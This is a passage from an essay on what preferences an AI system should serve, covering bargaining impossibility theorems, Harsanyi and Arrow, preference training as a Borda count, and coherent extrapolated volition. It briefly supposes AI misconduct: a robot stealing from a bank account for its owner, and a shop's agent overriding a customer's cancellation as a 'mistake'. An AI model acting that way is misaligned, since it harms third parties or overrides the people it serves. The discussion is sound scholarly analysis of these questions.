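Although the tenant has to listen to the music, the $200 has to go to someone else, perhaps to a city fund or to residents of another street. The tenant bids honestly only if the bid doesn't affect how much money the tenant receives. If the money went to the tenant, the amount would equal the tenant's own bid, so the tenant's agent could bid $900 and collect $900. If the agent misjudged and bid $1,100, it would stop a party worth five times as much as the quiet.

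### When either side can refuse

The pivotal charge has a worse problem if the user is free to refuse it. Suppose the party is worth only $150 to the user, while the tenant would still pay $200 for quiet. The tenant wins and pays $150 to the program. The user gets nothing for giving up a party the law allowed, so a user who expected this would not take part.

The program can fix this by paying the user the tenant's figure, $200, and charging the tenant the user's figure, $150. Both still have reason to be honest, because neither one's figure affects their own price. But the program loses $50 on every such deal, equal to the entire gain from the trade.

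Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no cleverer rule escapes this problem. A seller owns one indivisible thing that a buyer may want (here, the host "sells" the right to make noise). Each knows their own valuation but not the other's. The valuations are independent of each other, each could fall anywhere within some range, and the two ranges overlap. The traders care only about expected gains, and a dollar means the same to them however much money they have. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can do all of the following without an outside subsidy:

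- make honesty each side's best policy when the other side is honest;
- leave each side expecting to do at least as well as by staying out;
- make the deal whenever, and only when, the buyer values the thing more.

Letting agents haggle does not avoid the first requirement, because any procedure in which both sides play their best strategies has an equivalent in which both report their valuations honestly. A mediator could ask each side for its true valuation, work out the strategy it would have used, and apply the outcome those strategies would have produced. The theorem therefore covers every form of haggling, including a million offers a second between very capable agents.

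Myerson and Satterthwaite work out the case in which both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, which can be scaled to $0 to $1,000 for a host and a neighbour. Even under the best procedure, the two make a deal only if the neighbour's valuation exceeds the host's by at least $250. Guaranteeing every worthwhile deal would take a subsidy averaging about $167 across all cases, including those with no deal.

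No procedure can do better in this case than a simple game. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the neighbour's price is at least as high as the host's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. A host whose party is worth $600 does best to ask for $650, and a neighbour who values quiet at $800 does best to offer about $617. The offer is below the asking price, so they don't trade, although a price of $700 would have made each of them $100 better off.

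On these assumptions, about 44% of worthwhile deals fail, mainly those with the least at stake, and the deals that succeed capture 84% of the possible gains. That seems a good result by the standards of city government, and Krier can fairly compare it with a curfew that ignores everyone's circumstances. But he can't claim that faster agents will eliminate the remaining 16% loss, because it comes from private information and would persist even if bargaining were free.

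Agents could help more by making people's valuations less private. But Krier wants them to keep users' profiles confidential by using zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it. Such a proof could show that an agent calculated its bid correctly from a user's profile, but not that the user was honest when building the profile.

Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the theorem depends on a dollar always being worth the same to each trader. If people are sufficiently averse to risk, or their wealth has a large enough effect on what they would pay, two parties with private information can trade efficiently. Preston McAfee found in 1991 that the theorem can also fail when traders bargain over a continuous quantity, according to the textbook page *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*. This is encouraging for disputes over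 noise, since agents can negotiate over volume and finishing time as well as whether to hold the party.

A city might also post a fixed price for noise and let neighbours take it or leave it. The impossibility then disappears, but only because the procedure has a more modest goal, which is to find the deals that both sides would accept at that price. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) showed that the impossibility returns when there are several units or several kinds of goods.

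In *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024) study two players who have to learn their own payoffs over many rounds. Without property rights and payments, the players' combined payoff falls short of the best possible by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When the injured player can pay the other to choose differently, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. This result is encouraging for agents that are still learning what their users want. But in this model, the player receiving payments follows a learning rule that seeks the best reward available each round, so it does not pretend to prefer the harmful action in order to attract larger payments later, which is the kind of deception Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem is about.

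Krier mentions an encouraging trial in his interview with Benzell and Fradkin. Anthropic let agents trade goods on behalf of some of its employees, who were generally happy with the result. Fradkin's understanding was that people had listed household items they no longer needed. If so, this was an easy test, because people will accept almost any price for things they don't need. The theorem applies where the seller might plausibly value the item more than the buyer does.

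### When everyone must agree

Adding people makes private information a much bigger problem. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) consider a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's consent, where each person alone knows what a yes would be worth to them. If these values are independent, under very mild conditions the chance that the group reaches an efficient yes falls to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that yes is efficient.

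The developer's building shows why. Suppose each homeowner's loss from it is equally likely to be any amount up to $20,000, and the developer gains $15,000 per home. With 100 homes, the developer gains $1.5 million and the owners lose about $1 million in total, so the gain almost certainly exceeds the losses. But one owner's reported loss will hardly ever decide whether the deal succeeds, so if owners who reported $20,000 received much more than those who reported $2,000, nearly everyone would report $20,000. The payments therefore have to be almost equal, and close to $20,000 each to satisfy the most reluctant owners. That adds up to about $2 million, which is more than the developer gains, so the developer won't pay it.

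With only four homes and the same figures per home, the building is worth more than it costs about 96% of the time, but even the best voluntary procedure leads to approval only about 46% of the time. With 100 homes, the best procedure leads to approval less than once in 10,000 times.

Deryugina and colleagues describe research that found a similar pattern among firms drilling into shared oil fields. Groups of four or five companies could negotiate an agreement, groups of ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to step in, and groups of more than twelve reached no agreement.

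Large voluntary deals can succeed when the buyer stands to gain enough to meet even the most reluctant seller's price. In 2002 American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, after residents raised health concerns about fly ash from its power plant. The company paid well above market value, and the town's lawyers had threatened to sue.

Krier's truck is also in a better position than his developer, who needs every owner on one particular street to agree. The truck can use many different streets, so residents who ask for too much lose the fee to another street. In general, private information does less damage in markets with many buyers and sellers of close substitutes.

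The bargaining club doesn't solve this problem. Krier says the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition in a nanosecond and name a collective price, which would remove the effort of organising. But if the club pays each owner the average loss of $10,000, about half receive less than the minimum they would accept. If it pays enough to satisfy everyone, the price is again too high for the developer. The club can close the deal by letting some owners overrule others, but then the developer no longer has every homeowner's agreement, which was Krier's starting point.

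The tax on claimed prices does discourage bluffing, but it makes owners honest only if someone sets the rate correctly. Suppose an owner declares a price at which she must sell, her tax rate is *t*, and a buyer will appear at her true valuation with probability *q*. Raising her price by a dollar above that valuation brings in about *q* dollars on average and costs her *t* dollars in tax. She is honest only when

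$$t = q$$

A homeowner overstates her price if the tax rate is too low and understates it if the rate is too high. The right rate depends on how likely her home is to sell, which varies between homes and which the tax authority would have to estimate.

The tax also falls on owners who are telling the truth. Someone who really would lose $20,000 pays more than her neighbours for saying so, and under Krier's other rule she must also reimburse everyone who would have benefited from the building. These measures could get worthwhile projects built, but they would do so by making refusal expensive. The club would then resemble a local council with the power to tax, and its main advantage over existing councils would be better information about what residents want.

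## The view that everyone's preferences should count equally

A machine could also weigh people's interests itself, without the bargaining. If Robbie does harm because he considers only Harriet's preferences, his designers can make him give everyone else's the same weight. He would then have no reason to steal from someone's bank account for her, because the victim's loss would count as much as her gain.

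Counting everyone's preferences equally also helps people whom loyal agents and auctions serve badly. The tenant would not need an agent or any money, because the machine would consider how much the noise matters to the tenant, not the $200 the tenant could offer. If saving the user five minutes took a minute from each of thirty strangers, the machine would count thirty minutes lost against five saved. It is hard to see why people's distress should matter less when they don't own the robot.

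### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a mathematical argument for adding up people's preferences. It has four assumptions:

- Each person ranks gambles consistently enough that her ranking follows the expected value of some utility function.
- The group's ranking, which is the one a machine would act on, is consistent in the same way.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. If somebody prefers one and nobody prefers the other, the group prefers it too.
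- Everyone assigns the same probabilities to what will happen.

It follows that the group's ranking must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities, with a positive weight for each person:

$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n$$

In the proof, the group's score *W* can depend only on people's utilities, because the group is indifferent between two outcomes whenever everyone in it is. Tossing a fair coin between two outcomes gives each person the average of her utilities from them, and gives the group the average of its two scores. A score that averages whenever the utilities do must be a linear function of them, so *W* is a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference.

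The second assumption, that a group should rank gambles the way a single person does, is the easiest to resist. Suppose a father has one concert ticket and two daughters, and it would be equally good for either to go. Tossing a coin is then no better, on any weighted sum, than giving the ticket to the elder. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin is fairer because it gives both daughters a chance. Anyone who agrees with him has to reject the assumption.

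The theorem also does not determine the weights, and setting them all equal has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale for each person's utility. As Oesterheld (2018) points out in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, the functions *u* and 2*u* describe the same preferences equally well, but 2*u* counts for twice as much in a sum.

One could put everyone's preferences on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. If the only outcomes are a party and no party, the user and the tenant tie because each has 1 point at stake, even if the user barely cares and the tenant has an exam in the morning. If the scale covers every life a person could lead, the tie disappears, but the other preferences of a person with one overwhelming fear get less weight, because the fear takes up most of her scale.

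Harsanyi proposed imagining an equal chance of being each person affected, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. This leads to equal weights, but using it requires judging whether it is worse to be a light sleeper kept awake or a sociable person stuck at home, which is the comparison that was missing. People make such judgements all the time and often agree on them. A machine could learn from them, but it would then depend on what people think about one another's welfare as well as on what each person wants.

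### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's fourth assumption fails whenever people have different beliefs, with odd consequences. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell describe two people, Alice and Bob, who share a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

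If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose it instead gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each now expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy before the cake arrives.

Critch and Russell (2017) proved in *Servant of Many Masters* that no robot with fixed weights can follow a policy of giving the whole cake to Alice if it is one colour and to Bob if it is the other. Let Alice's weight be *r* and Bob's 1 − *r*. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30*r*, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*). Alice gets it all only if *r* is at least two-thirds, and Bob only if *r* is at most one-third. No single value of *r* satisfies both conditions, and seeing the cake's colour doesn't change *r*.

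The weights therefore have to move. Desai and colleagues proved that to leave no mutually preferred policy unused, a machine must multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the machine went on to observe:

$$\text{weight of person } j \;\propto\; w_j \times P_j(\text{observations so far})$$

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and Alice gets the cake. Small differences in judgement also add up. If one person repeatedly assigns 60% probability to what happens and another assigns 50%, the better forecaster has about 97% of the weight after twenty observations.

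An egalitarian has good reason to reject this. Splitting the cake produces a total utility of 40, while the bet produces 30 whatever the colour. Alice and Bob agree to the bet only because at least one of them is badly mistaken, so their agreement is poor evidence that the bet is good for them. The theorem also assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which is a strong assumption to make about millions of people who share a machine. A designer who wants people to count equally throughout can keep the weights fixed and have the machine use its own best forecast, but the machine will then sometimes reject a policy that everybody wanted.

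### Arrow's theorem

Calculating Harsanyi's sum requires knowing how strongly people hold their preferences. If a machine has only each person's ranking of the options, a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 limits how it can combine those rankings.

Suppose three flatmates share a cooking robot. Ana ranks curry above pasta above soup, Ben ranks pasta above soup above curry, and Cleo ranks soup above curry above pasta. Two of the three prefer curry to pasta, two prefer pasta to soup, and two prefer soup to curry. Each flatmate's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whatever the robot cooks, two flatmates would have preferred the same other dish.

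Arrow showed that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking without circles. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too;
- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two;
- no one person's preferences always decide the result.

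Harsanyi's sum avoids Arrow's impossibility result because it uses the strength of people's preferences, while Arrow's rules use only rankings. Two people who mildly prefer curry and one who is allergic to it can have the same rankings as three people with mild tastes. Ordinary preference training has the same limitation as Arrow's rules, since it collects comparisons without recording how much anyone cares.

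### Pooled training as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which voting rule preference training resembles when it pools comparisons from people who disagree. It is the *Borda count*, named after an eighteenth-century Frenchman, Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda score is its average chance of being preferred to another answer:

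$$\text{Borda}(a) = \text{average over other answers } b \text{ of } P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers in exactly this order if there are unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and the reward model can give each answer any score.

Suppose five people compare three replies to the question "Should I quit my job?" One reply is blunt, one is hedged, and one rambles. Three people rank them in that order, from best to worst. The other two rank the hedged reply first, the rambling one second, and the blunt one last.

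| Reply | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to hedged | Preferred to rambling | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Hedged | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The hedged reply wins, although a majority prefers the blunt one to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that preference training inherits. Without the rambling reply, the blunt one would have won by 60% to 40%, so the result depends on an answer that nobody ranks first, which breaks Arrow's second condition.

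The three people who like bluntness could also change the result by lying. If they marked the rambling reply above the hedged one, the hedged reply's score would drop to 40% and the blunt reply would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences whenever a developer pools their answers.

They are more worried about what happens to strong preferences. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20% gain 50. Mentioning it would raise utility by an average of 9.2 units per user, but four comparisons in five go against it because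 each user's preference counts equally, however strong it is. As a result, the students who most need the information are less likely to see it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also proved that training does recover it if people's disagreements have the same random pattern for every answer. That may be nearly true of disagreements caused by typing errors or passing moods, but it isn't true of the Pell Grant, where the disagreement is related to income.

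Their remedy is for the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, so that engineers can see where people disagree. They tried it on a dataset in which half the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the unsafe answer above the safe one for 25% of *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Using a score near the bottom of each answer's predicted range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This may be wise for jailbreaks, but it doesn't count everyone equally, because it gives extra influence to whoever would like an answer least.

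### What researchers have found since

The Borda result describes ideal conditions, and some common practices change the rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers replace each pair's votes with the majority's choice before training. Training then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, so the blunt reply would come first. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) likewise describes work in which preference training respects majorities, given an assumption about how people label the comparisons. Following the majority fixes the case of the five readers but not that of the Pell Grant, where the majority was the problem.

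An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers are in the pool, and language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer. A developer can therefore change the winner just by sampling more paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers that are close to many others, but someone still has to define when two answers are close.

A reward model can rank two answers in the opposite order from the one every annotator chose. It scores all answers with one set of parameters, and the values that best fit most comparisons may reverse a particular pair. Researchers first proved this for linear reward models and then for more expressive ones. The proofs show that this can happen, but not that it is common.

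In theory, circles like the flatmates' may be common. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result that, under general preferences, the probability of a circle somewhere among the options approaches 1 as the number of annotators grows. A single score per answer cannot represent a circle. *Nash learning from human feedback* avoids such scores by training a model so that no rival model's answers would be preferred to its own in more than half of comparisons. For the flatmates, such a model would choose each dish a third of the time.

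Nash learning also loses less welfare in the worst case than ordinary preference training. Halpern and colleagues report a result for utilities between 0 and 1, where η measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. In the worst case, the best possible policy delivers at least about η times the average utility of the policy that ordinary preference training finds. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee that this ratio stays below about η/2, and Nash learning achieves that bound.

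This limit comes from collecting so little information from each person. If annotators split evenly between two answers, they may all be nearly indifferent, or half may strongly prefer each answer. Under mild conditions, we can distinguish these cases by asking each person for two comparisons and recording who made them. Response times may also help, since they can indicate how strongly someone feels. I suspect that changes like these would help people like the Pell Grant students more than applying a better voting rule to the same choices.

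None of this helps people whose preferences are never collected. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that if a developer pools labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model is not optimising society's preferences. The survey also cautions that some proposed links to voting theory have so far appeared only in preprints.

### Would anyone buy an impartial robot?

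Suppose engineers solve all this, and Harriet's robot, Robbie, weighs everyone's preferences equally. An hour spent cooking her dinner would be worth 5 units to her, and an hour spent helping people in a famine would be worth 500 to them, so Robbie leaves to help them. Russell's slides list this as the "Somalia problem". If every impartial robot behaves this way, nobody will pay for one.

Russell responds, as he did about loyalty, that Robbie should favour Harriet to some extent. Robbie would then not give everyone's preferences equal weight, but a defender of equal weights can accept this. If nobody buys impartial robots, those robots can't help anyone. If a million households would buy robots that spend a tenth of their time on strangers, those strangers get as much help as 100,000 robots could give full time. Counting everyone equally is then a reason to build a somewhat partial machine,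 much as it can be a reason to let parents look after their own children first.

The argument is weaker when the buyer is a government or a charity, which might want an impartial machine. It also justifies favouring the buyer only as much as sales require. If people would buy a robot that spent half its time helping others, the argument would not justify building one that spent only a tenth of its time that way.

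### Which preferences go into the sum

Some people want others to suffer, and a sum that includes whatever people want counts satisfying that desire as a benefit. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes laboratory games, with names such as "Joy of Destruction", that researchers designed to study people's willingness to make others worse off even at a cost to themselves.

In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi excluded clearly antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they are what a person truly wants. He argued that someone who is hostile to others still belongs to the moral community, but that the hostile part of his personality does not. A sadist's wish for a good night's sleep would therefore still count in full. Russell proposes much the same for machines, which would give zero weight to sadism, pride and envy. Gabriel raises the separate question of excluding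 people, asking whether a machine that learns from human behaviour should leave out the behaviour of the manifestly unethical.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different distinction, between *personal preferences*, about what one gets oneself, and *external preferences*, about what other people get. He objected to counting external preferences, even kind ones. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. If their wishes count, each swimmer's enjoyment counts once for the swimmer and again for every admirer, while each theatregoer's enjoyment counts only once.

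Robert Goodin's 1986 essay *Laundering Preferences* argues for excluding some preferences before adding them up, instead of adding rights afterwards to block bad results. Goodin relies partly on people's own views about their preferences. A man may feel envy and wish he didn't, so leaving his envy out of the sum respects another of his preferences. Public argument also filters out some preferences, because people who have to justify a demand to others tend to drop the reasons they would be ashamed to give.

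All these rules give different instructions about the party. Suppose two more people have a stake in it: a neighbour across the hall, who dislikes the tenant and would enjoy the tenant's distress, and the tenant's sister, who would be upset by it. Assume also that utilities can be compared between people, and that the party is worth +30 to the user, −28 to the tenant, +12 to the hostile neighbour and −5 to the sister.

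| What the machine counts | Neighbour | Sister | Total for all four | Party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | +12 | −5 | +9 | Yes |
| Everything except hostile preferences (Harsanyi) | 0 | −5 | −3 | No |
| Only personal preferences (Dworkin) | 0 | 0 | +2 | Yes |

If the machine counts every preference, the neighbour's spite tips the balance and the party goes ahead. Harsanyi's rule excludes the spite, so the party is stopped. Dworkin's rule excludes both the spite and the sister's sympathy, so the party is allowed again. Goodin's approach probably gives the same result as Harsanyi's, since the neighbour would hardly argue in public that the party should go ahead because it will make the tenant miserable.

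The economist Yew-Kwang Ng holds that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for others, whether kind or malicious, where it makes their preferences diverge from their own welfare. This rule would exclude a grudge that gave the neighbour no pleasure. But he would enjoy the tenant's distress, so his +12 still seems to count and the party goes ahead.

Excluding envy can also change the decision. The tenant lives on $20,000 a year next to someone who makes $400,000. If 10 of the tenant's 28 units come from resentment of a rich neighbour's parties, a machine that ignores envy counts only the other 18, so the total under Harsanyi's rule rises from −3 to +7 and the party goes ahead. Part of that resentment may be a sense of injustice, and a rule that treats it as envy would tend to favour people who have more to be envied for.

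A machine would also have to know people's motives. If the hostile neighbour says he loves dance music, his preference looks the same as a guest's. A spiteful person who knows that the machine ignores spite has good reason to claim a different motive.

### The prude and the lewd

Preferences can cause trouble without being malicious. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen described two men, the Prude and the Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which one of them may read, or neither. The Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt the Lewd. The Lewd would most like the Prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

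A minimal respect for liberty seems to require that each man decide about his own reading:

- Between the Prude reading it and nobody reading it, the Prude decides, so nobody reading it is better.
- Between the Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, the Lewd decides, so the Lewd reading it is better.
- Both men prefer the Prude reading it to the Lewd reading it, so that is better too.

Together, these judgements form a cycle, so every option is worse than some other. Sen concluded that no rule covering all possible preferences can guarantee both that unanimous preferences prevail and that at least two people each have the final say over something private.

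A weighted sum never picks an option when everybody prefers another available one, so it gives up liberty. Suppose the Prude would lose 4 units by reading the book and 10 if the Lewd read it, while the Lewd would gain 6 by reading it and 10 if the Prude did. With equal weights, the sum is highest if the Prude reads the book, although the Prude would prefer that nobody read it.

| Who reads | All preferences counted | Only personal preferences counted |
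|---|---|---|
| The Prude | −4 + 10 = +6 | −4 |
| The Lewd | −10 + 6 = −4 | +6 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

An AI system that counted every preference, including those about what other people read, would give the book to the Prude, who doesn't want it, and keep it from the Lewd, who does. If it excluded preferences about other people, as Dworkin's view requires, it would let the Lewd read the book and leave the Prude alone, as a librarian surely would.

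The two men could agree that the Prude will read the book and the Lewd won't, which both would prefer to what the librarian does. But someone would have to check that the Prude was really reading and that the Lewd wasn't, and respect for liberty was meant to rule out policing people's private reading.

### Is the exclusion consistent?

Harsanyi excluded malice in the same essay in which he endorsed what he called *preference autonomy*, the principle that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for that person. On this principle, the tenant's distress benefits the hostile neighbour because he wants it, so leaving out that benefit can't be justified as correcting a mistake about what is good for him.

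Harsanyi replies that the sum expresses goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person does not require helping him to hurt another. This is sensible, but it changes the theory. A preference now has to pass a moral test to count, and that test has to come from somewhere other than the preferences.

Excluding external preferences also undermines Harsanyi's theorem, which justified summing preferences partly by assuming that the group should prefer whatever everyone in it prefers. The Prude and the Lewd both prefer the Prude reading the book to the Lewd reading it, yet a machine that ignores external preferences gives it to the Lewd. A designer can restate the assumption to cover only the preferences the machine counts, and the theorem will still hold, but the machine may then choose an outcome when everyone it serves prefers a different one.

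That drawback may be acceptable if it keeps malice out of the sum, and Harsanyi's narrow rule keeps it fairly small. It is larger under Dworkin's broader rule when the machine counts only human preferences, as Russell's first principle requires. A hen's suffering then counts only because some people mind about it, and their concern is an external preference, so a machine that ignores external preferences would ignore the hen's suffering too. Designers could count the hen's own preferences instead, but they would need to decide how much a hen's wish to walk about should weigh against a person's wish for cheap eggs.

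## The view that an AI should serve the preferences people would have on reflection

Leaving spite out of the sum requires a moral judgement that the spiteful neighbour may reject. A designer might instead hold people only to their own standards, by having the AI aim at what each person would want after learning the facts and thinking them through. If the neighbour would no longer feel spite after doing this, the AI could ignore his spite without overruling him.

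People already treat one another this way. Someone who lifts a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, wants water, and a friend who grabs the glass is helping him. Many countries let customers cancel what they bought from a doorstep salesman, because salesmen hurry people. Some gamblers ask casinos to turn them away, because they know they will want to gamble by the evening. We discount these choices because people make them in ignorance, in haste or under a compulsion, and they usually agree with us afterwards. On this view, an AI should correct for the same faults wherever it finds them and serve the preferences that remain. These are still the user's own preferences, so the AI doesn't need its own theory of how she should live.

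### From informed desires to an ideal adviser

Philosophers disagree about what to correct in people's preferences. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Suppose a woman has dreaded dogs since one bit her at age four. Her dread fails Brandt's test if it would fade as she kept picturing how gently her neighbour's spaniel behaves, while her wish to climb mountains passes if it would survive however often she vividly imagined frostbite.

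In the essay where he excluded malicious preferences, Harsanyi wanted to serve people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they had full information, reasoned carefully and were in the best frame of mind for choosing. The last condition matters because a widower who sells the family home a week after the funeral may know exactly what it is worth and still regret the sale.

A better-informed person can have different needs, though, as crazy88 and a co-author point out in a post on the forum LessWrong. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts. A fully informed version of him would not want to look it up, because he would already know. In 1986 Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. A fully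 informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, which would do him more good. Philosophers call accounts like Railton's *ideal adviser* theories.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extended the idea from one person to all of humanity, as a goal for a superintelligent machine. He starts with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition* is box B. Humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, is what people would want if they

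- knew more, as Fred would if someone told him where the diamond was;
- thought faster, and so found better ways of getting what they were after;
- were more like the people they wish they were;
- had grown up further together, instead of forming their views alone.

People would also have a say in which of their desires the machine should count, and they could replace the whole procedure.

Yudkowsky preferred this indirect goal to a list of moral principles because human psychology contains hundreds of drives. A machine given only ten of them would override the rest, perhaps keeping everyone safe while taking away their freedom.

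Even on reflection, people would disagree about some things, and he did not want a simple majority to decide. A strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and confused wish of 60%. He also made it easier to block an action than to authorise one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought this too weak a reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. He thought the machine should leave a question open or shut down safely when predictions of what people would want vary too widely.

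Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky worried that if every large change required broad agreement, humanity might get stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He came to treat these rules as guesses about the kind of world people might choose, and thought they belonged in the initial design only if they did not make that design hard to replace. The machine would first work out what procedure humanity wanted instead. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, has the machine act only to the extent that most existing people, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same thing. For example, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to become paperclips, but they might not agree on pizza toppings.

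He expected such a machine to set a few background rules and leave the details of people's lives alone. It might therefore give no guidance on one party, so an everyday assistant would still need a separate target.

### Can one mind compare the lives it might lead?

An ideal adviser has to know what every life open to a person would be like. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. In the summary by crazy88 and a co-author, some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. For instance, a man who has spent forty years in a monastery can't find out what it would have been like to go to sea at eighteen.

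The most plausible solution is for the adviser to live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life alongside a thousand others is very different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. Even a sane adviser might give terrible advice. After living near-perfect lives, it could regard an ordinary life the way we might regard our own lives after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

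Connie Rosati made a related objection in an article that Norlin (1995) reviewed. Someone can easily compare liquorice and peach ice cream because trying them doesn't change who she is. Choosing between a life of close attention to other people's feelings and a life of stubborn obtuseness is different, because she is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. She can fully appreciate either life only if she has the sensibilities suited to it. An adviser who could switch between these sensibilities would have no settled character from which to prefer one life to the other.

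Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her objections apply only if full information means knowing everything there is to know. A theory could instead be based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Such a person could exist, but she may not be able to compare the monastery with the sea either, so the theory would sometimes give no answer.

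crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament. An AI would simulate many versions of the person, developed along different paths, and let them vote and trade with one another. No version would have to live every life, and a woman's informed selves at twenty and at sixty could bargain over their differences. Someone would still have to allocate the seats. If most of the lives she could lead would drive her insane, choosing members at random would give the mad a majority. The parliament also doesn't clearly prevent its members from despising her ordinary life. But CEV doesn't need to define a person's good. It only needs reasonably accurate evidence of what she values, so it can tolerate errors that would sink a philosophical theory.

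*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* rejects the comparison itself. It argues that how someone would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant to how good that life would be for her, and that only her feelings about a life while leading it count. An AI that accepted this argument would try to predict how she would feel about each life while leading it, instead of asking an adviser to rank them.

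This matters little when someone is choosing between two flights, but it is serious when she asks an AI whether to take religious vows or have a child, because either choice will change what she cares about.

### When the order matters

Even an adviser who could take in every fact might reach a different conclusion depending on which facts came first. Order does not affect an ideal reasoner's beliefs, because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor and the product is the same in any order. But order may affect desires. If a woman reads a harrowing account of a slaughterhouse and then spends a month with a farmer she likes, her attitude to meat may end up different than if she had met the farmer first.

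In a toy model of the problem, her concern for farm animals runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5, and she gives up meat if it ends above 0.5. The book moves her concern halfway from its current value to 1, and the farmer moves it halfway to 0.

$$\text{book, then farmer:}\quad 0.5 \to 0.75 \to 0.375$$

$$\text{farmer, then book:}\quad 0.5 \to 0.25 \to 0.625$$

She eats meat in the first case and gives it up in the second, although she has had the same experiences in both. Further reflection doesn't help, because if she keeps alternating between the two experiences, her concern ends up swinging between one-third and two-thirds, and her choice always depends on which experience came last.

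One reply, in the spirit of CEV, is to run the reflection in many orders and act only on what most of them agree on. If nine orders in ten lead her to give up meat, that is useful evidence about her. If only five do, the AI can tell her that reflection doesn't settle the question and leave the choice to her. This is sensible, but it abandons the idea that everyone has a single set of reflective preferences for an AI to discover. The result also depends on which orders the designer tries.

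### Who does the reflecting?

Nobody can complete the reflection this view requires before making each choice, so a model has to predict where it would lead, and whoever builds the model can influence the prediction. For example, if a shop's AI agent predicts that a customer would, on reflection, be glad to keep her membership, it can treat her attempt to cancel as a mistake to correct.

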